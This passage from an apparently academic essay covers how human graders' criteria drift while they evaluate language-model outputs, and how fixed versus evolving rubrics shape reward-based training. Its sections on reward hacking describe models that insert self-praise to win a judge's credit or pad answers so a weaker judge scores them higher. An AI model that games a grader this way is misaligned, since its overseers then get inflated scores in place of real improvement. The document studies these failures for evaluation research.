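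The sociologist Christoph Deutschmann raises a related doubt in his response to Christopher Ansell's book on pragmatism and government, which Berk (2012) reviewed in the same forum, in *The pragmatist promise of a workable democracy*. Deutschmann accepts that people can learn together when they meet face to face and share some interests. He doubts that this works across a nation or a continent, where the parties are strangers, their interests may conflict, and they have deadlines to meet.

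Sabel and Simon's best counterexample is the Montreal Protocol, the international agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries report on what they have done, technical committees grant exceptions where no substitute exists, and a fund helps poorer countries pay for the change. Use of the chemicals has fallen dramatically. The threat of trade sanctions, particularly for false reports, reinforced the cooperation, as Ralston's argument would suggest. But the protocol's members had an easier task than the EU's water agencies, because relatively few firms made the chemicals, while millions of farms and households affect the rivers. They also kept the same aim and mostly had to decide how fast to move towards it.

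The Montreal Protocol shows that experimentalist methods can work on a large scale when penalties support them. The record on rivers supports the narrower claim that peers can make one another's measures comparable. It doesn't show that they will protect a demanding goal when most of them are about to miss it.

### Who should be able to change a shared standard

In *The Institutional Configuration of Deweyan Democracy*, Simon (2012) asks how people can keep reassessing their norms while keeping them stable enough to live by. The directive's six-year plans are one answer, since a water company can build a treatment plant knowing roughly what it will have to achieve. The arthritis specialists' changes between trials worked similarly. But a river takes much longer to recover than a trial takes to run, so a government that changes the standard between plans can still be doing so before anyone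 knows whether the old one was achievable.

Anyone the standard affects should be able to propose a change, including people who would profit from it. As Dewey put it, "only the man who wears the shoe knows where it pinches". A mining company may know of a fault in the permit rules that nobody else has noticed. But the company shouldn't be the main source of evidence that the fault exists, and neither it nor a government about to miss the target should decide alone whether to make the change.

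Those deciding whether to change a standard also need to hear from people who would lose by the change, such as anglers and water suppliers downstream, while leaving the standard alone is still an option. These people have to stay watchful even when relations are good. Berk describes a study of special education in Madison, Wisconsin, where parents worked so successfully with the professionals that the parents came to trust them and stopped paying attention.

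The evidence for a change should be published before the decision, along with the name of whoever asked for the change. It would also help to publish results under both the old rule and the new one, as some researchers do when they depart from a preregistered plan. The European Environment Agency has done something similar for chemical status. Mercury and a few other long-lasting pollutants are so widespread that they account for most of the failures, and without them about 80 per cent of surface waters would pass instead of 29. With both figures, readers can see the mercury problem and are less likely to think that decades of work on other pollutants achieved nothing.

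## Grading the outputs of language models: criteria that change during grading

A developer who builds a product on a large language model, a program that generates text in response to written instructions, may change her standards for its output several times in an afternoon. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers' emails. The developer can't read thousands of replies every time she edits the instructions (the *prompt*), so she writes a list of criteria, such as "gives the refund deadline", and uses a second model to check every reply against it. She also grades a sample of replies herself to see whether the second model's verdicts match hers. This comparison works only if her idea of a good reply stays reasonably steady while she grades.

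### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, describe a tool called EvalGen that helps developers with this work. It has four steps:

1. The tool sends the developer's prompt to GPT-4, a language model, which returns a list of suggested criteria. She deletes, edits or adds to them.
2. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Some are short programs, for instance to count words, and others are instructions for a language model, for instance to judge tone.
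3. While she waits, she grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
4. For each criterion, the tool keeps the check that agrees best with her grades, and shows her a report card.

The report card gives two figures. *Coverage* (C) is the share of the outputs she graded bad that fail at least one check. The *false failure rate* (F) is the share of the outputs she graded good that also fail one. The tool combines them into a single score:

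alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

In a trial on notes from 84 conversations between doctors and patients, the checks rejected a third of the bad outputs (C = 0.33) and a tenth of the good ones (F = 0.10), which gives an alignment of 48 per cent.

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine developers use the tool for up to 40 minutes each. A language model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out many of those criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Some changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*.

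Some of the changes specified a criterion, and others replaced one. Several developers had a criterion against hashtags. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. The criterion's wording allowed both, so choosing between them was specification. Two other developers began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. This was replacement, because an output can meet the new criterion and fail the old one.

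The second kind of change can make a model look much better without improving it. Suppose each output lists three items, and each item independently has a 90 per cent chance of being a proper noun. All three are proper nouns in 73 per cent of outputs (0.9³), and at least two are proper nouns in 97 per cent. A developer who changes the criterion from "all" to "most" therefore cuts the failure rate from 27 per cent to 3 per cent.

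One developer, by contrast, twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. A person who grades consistently may therefore be following a standard they no longer believe in.

### How much the nine can show

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before judging outputs, and that some criteria appear to depend on the specific outputs a person has seen. These claims have different consequences. If people only need to see some outputs first, a developer can grade a practice batch, settle her criteria, and apply them to a new batch. But if her criteria depend on the specific outputs she sees, she may change them again whenever the model changes.

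The study is good evidence that criteria drift happens, since a few clear cases are enough to show that, but it provides little evidence of how common drift is. Even with a random sample of developers, five out of nine would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 21 to 86 per cent, and these nine were volunteers who had answered a Twitter post about this problem. All nine also used criteria that GPT-4 had suggested, so some of them may have been correcting the model's list rather than revising their own standards.

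The study also cannot show that settling the criteria in advance was impossible. The developers did not do so, but they had an unfamiliar task and less than an hour. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs. The researchers compare the situation to a court of law, where new cases keep arriving and the criteria never fully settle. They may be right, but no one in the study graded for long enough to test this.

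### Criteria written before and after

In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) had participants write criteria in two stages. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or had help with their studies. Each participant first read three prompts, such as a request for advice on a breakfast cereal, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers to each prompt, from three different models, and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

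People wrote about as many criteria after seeing the answers as before. The experts started with professional standards, such as that a recommended cereal should have less than 20 per cent of the daily value of added sugar. Lay people cared more about layout and plain wording, and the models' criteria mostly restated the prompt.

After reading the answers, people often added criteria about mistakes and omissions. One answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, so she added that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. This looks like articulation, because dietitians were already writing criteria about diets to avoid, and she would presumably have objected to these two if asked.

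People also added criteria that matched features of the answers. The dietitians had written no criteria about visual formatting or ease of understanding beforehand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding. One asked for a bulleted list of foods after seeing answers laid out that way. All three groups became more alike in this respect. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether they were seeing real drift or something closer to *overfitting*, in which a statistical model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data.

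Szymanski and colleagues can't answer that question with their design, because they asked people in the second stage to refine or add criteria, and nobody did this without seeing any answers. A dietitian given another fifteen minutes but no answers to read might also have thought of asking for a clear layout. The researchers also did not test whether either set of criteria led to better grading.

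Other recent studies have found similar changes. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people who had experience with automated grading as they scored job applications, essays, patients' records or product listings, and found that the participants discovered their criteria gradually. Three of the researchers had also worked on EvalGen, so this isn't an independent replication. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts on a chatbot project reworded their criteria and adjusted their scales when they disagreed with the grading model. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating model outputs merged several criteria into a few overall impressions and relied on superficial features such as an answer's length and number of references. The criteria graders use may therefore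 differ from the written ones from the start.

### Three explanations

Graders may just be putting into words what they already wanted. This explains the dietitian's objection to carb cycling well, but it poorly explains the switch from "all" to "most" proper nouns. The two developers had at first failed outputs that broke the stricter rule, and if they had wanted "most" all along, they should have passed some of those outputs.

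Another possibility comes from research on *constructed preference*, in which Paul Slovic and others argued that people often have no complete ranking of their options in mind and instead form a preference when asked for one. People may choose one option over another in a direct comparison, yet give the other a higher score when rating each on a scale. They also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90 per cent survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10 per cent mortality rate", although the two mean the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this research to people who compare model outputs, particularly where the task is ambiguous or involves values. It accepts that such preferences can still rest on legitimate considerations that people weigh differently in different contexts. The developers who disagreed about "#Nike" may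 have had no definite view until they had to grade it, just as Dewey's man in the suit shop perhaps had no definite view on how far to defer to his future tastes until he had to choose.

The third explanation is that the outputs anchored the graders. Someone who has read forty outputs with stray common nouns may start to see them as normal. Anchoring can be one way people construct a preference, so the two explanations overlap. But anchoring implies something more specific, that the criteria will move towards whatever the model does. This would be the most worrying explanation for anyone testing the model, because the model's faults would help set the standard.

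### Tests that could separate them

Suppose a developer graded ten outputs by instinct and only later wrote down a criterion about tone. She could regrade those outputs without seeing her old grades. If she had wanted the criterion met all along, few grades should change, because the old ones should already fit it. If the outputs had anchored her, her new grades should be more lenient about faults the model often produces.

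She would also need to know how often her grades change for no reason. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, provide some evidence. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, the researchers rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea written by people. The human-written idea was the same on both occasions, but nobody told the researchers that an idea would be repeated.

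The repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher on average the second time, on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have changed, despite the paper's title. Individual ratings changed a good deal. Agreement between a researcher's two ratings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect, and one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person had changed their mind. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities.

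These results suggest that people can apply stable criteria inconsistently. A developer who reverses 8 of her 60 grades may have changed her standards, or she may just have applied the same standards differently on another day, as ordinary graders do. But Zhang and colleagues gave the researchers a fixed list of eight qualities, so the study provides little evidence about how people form criteria.

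Changing the order of the outputs would help show where developers' criteria come from. Suppose one group of developers starts with outputs from a careless model and another with outputs from a careful one, and both eventually see the same hundred outputs. If the developers knew what they wanted all along, the two groups should end up with similar criteria. If the outputs anchored them, the first group should be more likely to settle for "most". If they built their criteria on the spot in some other way, the results might differ from person to person without following the model's faults. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the order of ideas affected the rating of the repeated one, but again their criteria were fixed. Szymanski and colleagues varied the order of the answers to prevent bias, not to measure the effect of order.

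Fresh graders could test whether the final criteria express what the first grader meant by applying her original and final criteria to outputs they had never seen, without knowing her grades. If they agree with her first, instinctive grades more often when using the final criteria than when using the original ones, she has probably articulated a standard she already held. If they agree only with her later grades, her standard has probably changed. Their agreement can't show that the criteria are good, just as agreement between psychiatrists can't show that a diagnosis identifies a single illness. Asking some of the graders to choose between "all" and "most" before they see any outputs would also help. If they choose "most" because a stray common noun does little harm to the product, the developer has a reason for the change that doesn't depend on how often the model makes the mistake.

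### Whether a principle can apply itself

Some of this may be unavoidable for philosophical reasons. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on *hermeneutics*, the study of interpretation, to argue that a general principle rarely settles what to do in a particular case. Suppose a company tells its graders to prefer answers that are helpful and avoid harm, and a customer asks how many painkillers would be dangerous. A parent with small children needs a clear answer, but someone in despair might use the same answer to hurt himself. The two principles conflict, and neither determines which should take priority.

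Razeghi relies on a study by Buyl and colleagues of the comparisons people make between answers to train language models. The study sorts these comparisons into cases where all the relevant principles favour the same answer, cases where principles conflict, and cases where no principle decides between the answers. The last two kinds made up a large share of the data, and graders sometimes disagreed even in the first kind. Razeghi concludes that whoever grades the hard cases has much of the real power, and that graders should record their reasons, as judges do, so that others can review them.

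A defender of fixed criteria can accept all this and reply that it shows a need for judgement rather than new criteria. A court that decides whether a driver took "reasonable care" on an icy road applies the law without changing it. Immanuel Kant pointed out that if people needed a further rule to apply every rule, they would need an endless series of rules. Everyone therefore has to use judgement at some point, including people who never revise their criteria.

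The reply works well for a single case, but less well when the grader has to pass her decision on. If a developer decides that "Nike" is acceptable when it comes from "#Nike", she has judged one tweet. If she wants a model to grade thousands of tweets the same way, she has to write the decision down, which makes the criterion on her list more specific. If she leaves it out, the model will still grade those tweets one way or the other, without anyone having chosen which.

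Razeghi's argument doesn't justify every change, however. Graders have to interpret "no hashtags" because it is unclear, but "all" can't reasonably be read as "most". The developers who changed "all" to "most" needed a different defence, such as evidence that a few common nouns did not matter to the product's users.

### When to stop changing the criteria

Researchers disagree about when developers should settle their criteria. Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any outputs, so that professional standards come first, and then letting them look for mistakes and omissions if there is enough money. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of recommended practices for using language models as judges, also puts the goal and the concept before the specific criteria, and asks anyone who proposes new criteria to explain how they validated them. Shankar and colleagues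 think people should refine their criteria while they grade outputs, with tools that make this quick.

These recommendations can be combined. A developer can write her criteria before seeing any outputs, revise them freely on a practice batch, and then freeze them before grading a new batch. She should freeze them before comparing two versions of her product, because by then she may prefer one. Changing a criterion after that without disclosing it would be much like switching the outcome measure in a clinical trial. If the new batch contains a serious fault that nobody anticipated, she should report it separately and add a criterion for the next round.

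If she does change a criterion, she also has to decide how much to grade again. Suppose that 90 per cent of the items her old prompt produces are proper nouns, but only 80 per cent of those from her new prompt are. With three items in each output, the share of outputs that pass is:

| | "All" must be proper nouns | "Most" must be |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 73% | 97% |
| New prompt | 51% | 90% |

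The new prompt is worse by either criterion. But if she graded the old prompt by "all", relaxed the criterion, and graded only the new prompt by "most", she would see a rise from 73 to 90 per cent and think she had improved her product. She needs to grade both prompts by the same criterion, and ideally report both columns.

Regrading everything by hand often takes too long. At 20 seconds each, 60 outputs take 20 minutes, but 5,000 take almost 28 hours. Developers also disagree about how many records a correction should affect. One participant in the study by Chopra and colleagues wanted a correction to affect only similar records and complained that the model had rescored everything. Another expected it to affect all the records and found that few had changed. The study's tool, Attune, lets users build up a set of records they have graded themselves and compares every revision with it. This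 gives them a stable basis for comparison, but if they have changed their minds since grading those records, Attune will count a correct new score as an error. A developer who changes a criterion should therefore regrade at least the records in her own set, without looking at the old grades.

She could then leave the remaining thousands of outputs to the grading model, provided that it responds to the change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations by reversing the meaning of the criteria and leaving the answers alone. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 16.8 per cent did with the model Gemma and 32.2 per cent with LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since another language model wrote them, although the researchers checked them by hand. Even so, a developer who edits a criterion and runs the grading model again may get much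 the same verdicts as before.

Some verdicts may also change when the criterion hasn't. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes measuring this by having a model grade the same 400 pieces of code five times against the same list of criteria. Any differences between those runs come from the grading alone. The developer could do the same on a small scale by running her grading model twice with the old criterion and once with the new one. She should include some outputs that the change ought to affect, such as a list with two proper nouns and one common noun, and check that those are the verdicts that change.

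## Training language models on scoring rubrics, fixed and revised

A developer who has a list of criteria and a grading model can use them to train a language model as well as to test it. She has the model write answers, grades them, and adjusts it so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This is *reinforcement learning*, and the score is the *reward*. It is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as in arithmetic. For questions without a single right answer, such as requests for medical advice, researchers have started to use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each question. A second model, the *judge*, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and then

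reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Criteria with negative weights describe mistakes. Suppose the rubric for a question about a sudden headache gives 5 points for advising an urgent visit to a doctor and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and takes off 2 for recommending a dose without asking the patient's age. The maximum is 8 points, so an answer that advises the visit but doesn't ask about other symptoms, and also makes the mistake, scores (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375.

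The usual training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Only score differences within the group matter, so if every answer advises the visit to a doctor and gets the same 5 points for it, that criterion has no effect.

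### Rubrics that never change

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set the criteria before training and did not change them. For each of about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria.

In one comparison, researchers trained models on questions from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for which doctors wrote rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others. A model trained on machine-written rubrics scored 35.9 per cent, and one trained on a judge's overall mark out of ten scored 23.9. The doctors' rubrics worked about as well, at 34.8 per cent. Using the same list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", for every question worked less well.

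The same judge marked the training answers and the answers in the main tests, so a model could have scored well merely by learning what that judge marks highly. But Gunjal and colleagues also tested their models on multiple-choice science questions, where this doesn't help, and training on rubrics beat training on overall marks by up to 7 per cent.

Models that grade answers against a rubric make mistakes. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a model decided 819 times whether a student's chemistry answer met a criterion, and it agreed with the human graders 78 per cent of the time. Occasional mistakes matter more in training than in an examination, because the model being trained writes thousands of answers and anything that earns an undeserved point becomes more common.

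### How models exploit a fixed rubric

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier research, in which models learned to praise their own answers. A sentence such as "The following advice is the most relevant" often led the judge to mark the answer as relevant.

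Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a model's progress was of this kind. They trained models with a weaker judge and regularly had three stronger judges mark the same answers by the same rubrics. On medical questions, the share of criteria newly marked as met by the weaker judge but rejected by all three stronger judges rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. The most common mistake was to give credit for a criterion that asked for two things when the answer contained only one. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

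A better judge can't make up for something the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared judges with and without the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a particular fact, so the trained model included more. Its answers became more complete, but also more long-winded and less accurate. A dislike of long answers might explain why the judges without a rubric preferred the original model, but it would not explain the lower marks for accuracy. Doctors who suppressed extra heartbeats had the same problem, since their patients met the criterion but died more often.

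Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the divergence over time. On medical questions, a stronger judge's score for one model peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps, then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72 per cent. Yang and colleagues argue that bias in the stronger judge could not explain the decline, because a constant bias would lower all its scores equally. However, a bias against one style of answer could lower the average score as that style became more common. If the stronger judge scored answers with bullet points 10 points too low, and the share of such answers grew from 20 to 80 per cent, its average score would fall by 6 points even if the answers were no worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot exclude errors that change with the answers. They also found that the model's answers had become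 less varied and more like templates, which makes hacking the likelier explanation.

A fixed rubric can also stop being useful without any hacking. Once all the answers to the headache question advise seeing a doctor and ask about other symptoms, they get the same score and the model can learn nothing more from the rubric, even if some answers are much clearer than others.

A defender of fixed criteria can reply that the researchers should write a better rubric and start again. They could add a criterion against self-praise, but only after noticing the problem, and the next model might exploit the rubric in a different way.

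### OnlineRubrics

Rezaei and colleagues proposed in October 2025 that the rubric should grow during training. Their method, OnlineRubrics, repeats these steps:

1. For each question, the current model writes eight answers and an older version writes eight more. The older version is either the original model or the one from the previous step.
2. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs. It looks for differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new criteria with weights. Its instructions require it to base each criterion on one of the two answers.
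3. It then merges criteria that overlap, which leaves about eight.
4. The judge marks the answers by the old and new criteria together, and the training uses the resulting rewards.

At the next step the human-written criteria are still there, but the list of new ones starts again from nothing.

Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers both mention it, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid. Both score 9/9, or 1, so the training favours neither.

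Now suppose o3-mini adds a criterion worth 3 points, "says that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide". One answer scores 12/12, or 1, and the other 9/12, or 0.75. If these are the only two answers in the group, the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the new criterion were worth only 1 point, the scores would be 1 and 0.9, but the advantages would not change. When the old criteria no longer separate the answers, a new one that does determines the direction of training, however small its weight.

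That is worrying here because the statement about carbon dioxide is false, since sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Rezaei and colleagues cite the statement as an example of a good feature that a fixed rubric would overlook. A model looking for differences between answers could easily make the same mistake, because comparing the answers shows that they differ but not which one is right.

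### A bound on the error from missing criteria

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. They suppose that there is a true and complete set of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. Let *g*ᵤ be the change that training would make to the model with the complete set, and *g*ᵣ the change it makes with the actual rubric. Then

‖*g*ᵤ − *g*ᵣ‖ ≤ √E[‖∇ log π‖²] × ‖*w*ᵢ‖₁

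The left side is the distance between the two changes. On the right, ‖*w*ᵢ‖₁ is the total size of the missing criteria's weights, and the square root measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers (π) respond to small changes in the model. The error in each training step is therefore at most proportional to the weight of what the rubric leaves out. If the missing criteria have weights of 3 and 2, adding the one with weight 3 to the rubric lowers the limit on the error by 60 per cent.

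Reducing the bound on the error does not guarantee a smaller error. Suppose the complete rubric for the limewater question had two more criteria worth 3 points each, and each answer met a different one. Both answers would deserve 12/15, so the equal scores under the original rubric were correct. Adding only one of the missing criteria halves the bound but makes the comparison wrong. The bound also covers only criteria that belong to the true set, so it guarantees nothing about a criterion that rewards a false statement.

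The argument's first assumption, that the true criteria already exist and the method only finds them, is the part that matters for the dispute about fixed and emergent criteria. If it holds, the standard never changes during training and researchers only learn more about it, which a defender of fixed criteria can easily accept. But if people have no settled view on whether an answer about limewater should include extra chemistry, that criterion has no true weight and the theorem does not apply to it.

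### What OnlineRubrics achieved

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 1,500 general questions and, separately, on 1,864 expert questions in mathematics and science. The initial rubrics, written by people, averaged about 10 criteria for a general question and 18 for an expert one. The table gives results for the version that compares answers with those from the previous step. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge compares the model's answers with another model's. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

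| Test | Before training | Fixed human rubrics | OnlineRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, rubric score | 55.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Expert questions, rubric score | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 34.7 | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

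OnlineRubrics did better than fixed rubrics on every test, but some of the gains are small. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 1.9-point gain there is about four questions. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 after adjustment for length, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers.

The rubric scores in the first two rows come from questions that Rezaei and colleagues had kept out of the training, and the rubrics for these questions contained only fixed, human-written criteria. The evidence for the new criteria is therefore that they helped the model meet old ones. This is a strong check, because o3-mini could not raise the model's scores by changing the test. But it does not measure improvements or harms that the people who wrote the rubrics had not thought of.

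Other researchers have had less success with OnlineRubrics. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on HealthBench's hardest questions. A model with 8 billion parameters trained this way scored 37.7 per cent, about the same as with fixed rubrics. A model half that size scored 8.0 per cent, down from 22.5 per cent before training. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once and had a reason to want their own method to win, so this is weak evidence that OnlineRubrics fails in general. It does suggest that revising a rubric during training can make a model much worse.

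### Three methods from 2026

In EvoRubrics, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, one language model has two sets of adjustable parameters, one for answering questions and one for writing rubrics. At each step it writes several answers and several rubrics, and a judge marks every answer by every rubric. The training rewards an answer for its average score. It rewards a rubric for four things, with equal weight:

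- spreading the answers' scores widely
- containing criteria that differ from one another
- resembling a reference rubric by doctors
- helping the model to revise its answers so that they score higher on the reference rubric

The judge and the reference rubrics stay fixed. The smaller model scored 36.6 per cent on the hard HealthBench questions, compared with 27.8 per cent for a model trained directly on the doctors' rubrics.

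Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, change much less. They trained a model to write video scripts, eight for each request. A criterion can be replaced only when all eight scripts get full marks on it. GPT-5.4 then writes up to three replacements, and the other criteria and scores stay the same. In one case, all eight scripts included the requested elements, and the new criterion required the events to make causal sense. One script dropped from full marks to zero because it explained its ghost as a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unaccounted for.

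Tian and colleagues tested the scripts with twelve measures that never changed. In their best version, the new criteria were about flaws in the current scripts. Averaged over four training runs, this version scored 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics. Using criteria about desirable qualities instead produced about half the gain. Two other methods for changing rubrics, which Tian and colleagues adapted for this task, did slightly worse than fixed rubrics.

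Replacing a criterion that every script meets does no immediate harm, because the criterion was no longer affecting the training. But any later script that failed it would have lost points, and without that penalty a model might stop including the requested elements. Tian and colleagues report that later scripts still mostly met the old requirements.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, a method that trains one model both to answer and to write rubrics, alternating between the two. When too many groups of answers get uniformly high scores, training switches to rubric writing. The model is then given pairs of answers that the old rubric barely separated, and is rewarded for writing a new rubric that widens the gap between their scores without reversing their order. A small judge stays fixed throughout training.

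RACE averaged 73.0 across eight tests, mostly of reasoning, knowledge and coding. EvoLM, an earlier method that alternates on a fixed schedule, averaged 71.3. RACE's advantage depends on its settings, as its average fell to 71.4 when Chen and colleagues made it switch more often or changed how many groups it set aside. Some rubrics also still stopped distinguishing between answers under RACE. In about a quarter of the groups, all the answers got the same score, nearly always a high one. That share did not grow during training, whereas with a fixed schedule it reached 44 per cent.

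| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Extra criteria, new at each step | Human-written rubrics, judge | Human-written rubrics for other questions, public tests |
| EvoRubrics | The rubric writer and its criteria | Doctors' reference rubrics, judge | Doctors' rubrics for other questions, public tests |
| RARE | Criteria that every answer fully meets | All other criteria, judge | Twelve fixed measures, human preferences |
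| RACE | The rubric writer and its criteria | Judge | Public tests, mostly with known answers |

Like Laudan's scientists, all these researchers hold some standards fixed while revising others. Laudan's scientists could later revise the standards they had held fixed, but in these methods the judge and the final test stay fixed throughout.

### Whether the new criteria were better or only different

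A changing rubric could help even if the new criteria were no better than the old, because training would reinforce a trick less if it earned points only at some steps. Yang and colleagues tested this by randomly dropping some of the criteria at each step, without adding new ones. They dropped the same criteria for every answer to a question and scored the answers on the rest.

On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 50.4 per cent with the full rubric and 57.4 per cent with about half of it removed. On medical questions, the corresponding scores were 28.2 and 30.1 per cent. The hacking became less severe but did not stop. With the reduced rubric, the science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

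None of the four methods' main comparisons isolates the effect of varying the criteria, so some of their gains may come from variety alone. The best evidence against that explanation comes from RARE, where criteria about flaws did better than criteria about desirable qualities under the same replacement rules. If only variety mattered, the content of the new criteria should have made little difference.

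### Whether the model and its standard drift together

When one program writes both the answers and the rubrics, both could drift away from what people want while the scores stay high. Suppose a medical model starts ending every answer with a long list of warnings, and the rubric writer, which learned from the same data, starts writing criteria that reward them. The scores would stay high, but patients would have more to read and no better advice. Human graders' criteria can also shift towards the outputs they see, but graders do not usually share the model's training.

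These methods don't reward the rubric writer when answers score well, so it has no incentive to make rubrics lenient, but it does have other bad incentives. EvoRubrics rewards it for spreading scores, and a rubric that only checked whether an answer had an even number of words would spread them as much as possible if half the answers passed. Ding and colleagues rely on the reference rubrics to prevent such results. They also tried a version without reference rubrics, which rewards a rubric if revising an answer to fit it raises the answer's score *on that same rubric*. A criterion such as "begins with a summary in bullet points" does very well under this reward, because few first drafts meet it and any revision can.

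RACE has a different weakness. If the old rubric slightly preferred the worse of two answers, RACE lowers the reward for a new rubric that ranks them correctly and raises it for one that prefers the worse answer even more strongly.

Ding and colleagues' version without references comes closest to a direct test of drift. All the trained versions started from a model already trained to imitate another model's medical answers. The table gives the smaller model's percentage scores on the hard HealthBench questions, on another set of medical questions (RaR-Medicine), and on FollowBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

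| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Imitation only | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Imitation, then fixed doctors' rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Imitation, then EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Imitation, then EvoRubrics without references | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

In the last row, the model improved by 10 points without references on HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by doctors and were not used to reward it. That gain would be surprising if the model's standards had drifted far from the doctors'. It lost about 4 points on each of the other tests, but fixed rubrics led to similar losses, so these are not good evidence of drift. They may just result from training on a narrow set of questions. The references seem to have prevented these losses, though this is based on only one run.

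Ding and colleagues think the rubric writer drifted towards safety, a prominent subject in the medical data. Its rubrics identified the better of two answers on 53.8 per cent of safety questions, compared with 28.8 per cent for the untrained model, but it got worse at judging whether answers followed instructions. The model that had only imitated medical answers already scored 57.5 per cent on safety and was just as poor on instructions, so the change probably came before the rubric writer and the answers began to influence each other.

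Standards can also drift when the same model writes the criteria and applies the test, as GPT-5.4 did for RARE. Tian and colleagues therefore asked five doctoral students in computer science to compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. The students preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13, with no clear preference in the other 9. This is good evidence that the scripts improved by human standards, although the students were not screenwriters. RACE's results on tests with known answers show that the model did not lose its ability to reason, but those tests do not measure whether its advice became more long-winded or evasive.

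In all these methods the judge's parameters stay fixed, which limits how far the standard can move but also leaves the judge's blind spots in place. Ding and colleagues used the same judge for training and testing, so the HealthBench scores would have risen even if EvoRubrics had only taught the model to exploit that judge.

### Checks that training cannot influence

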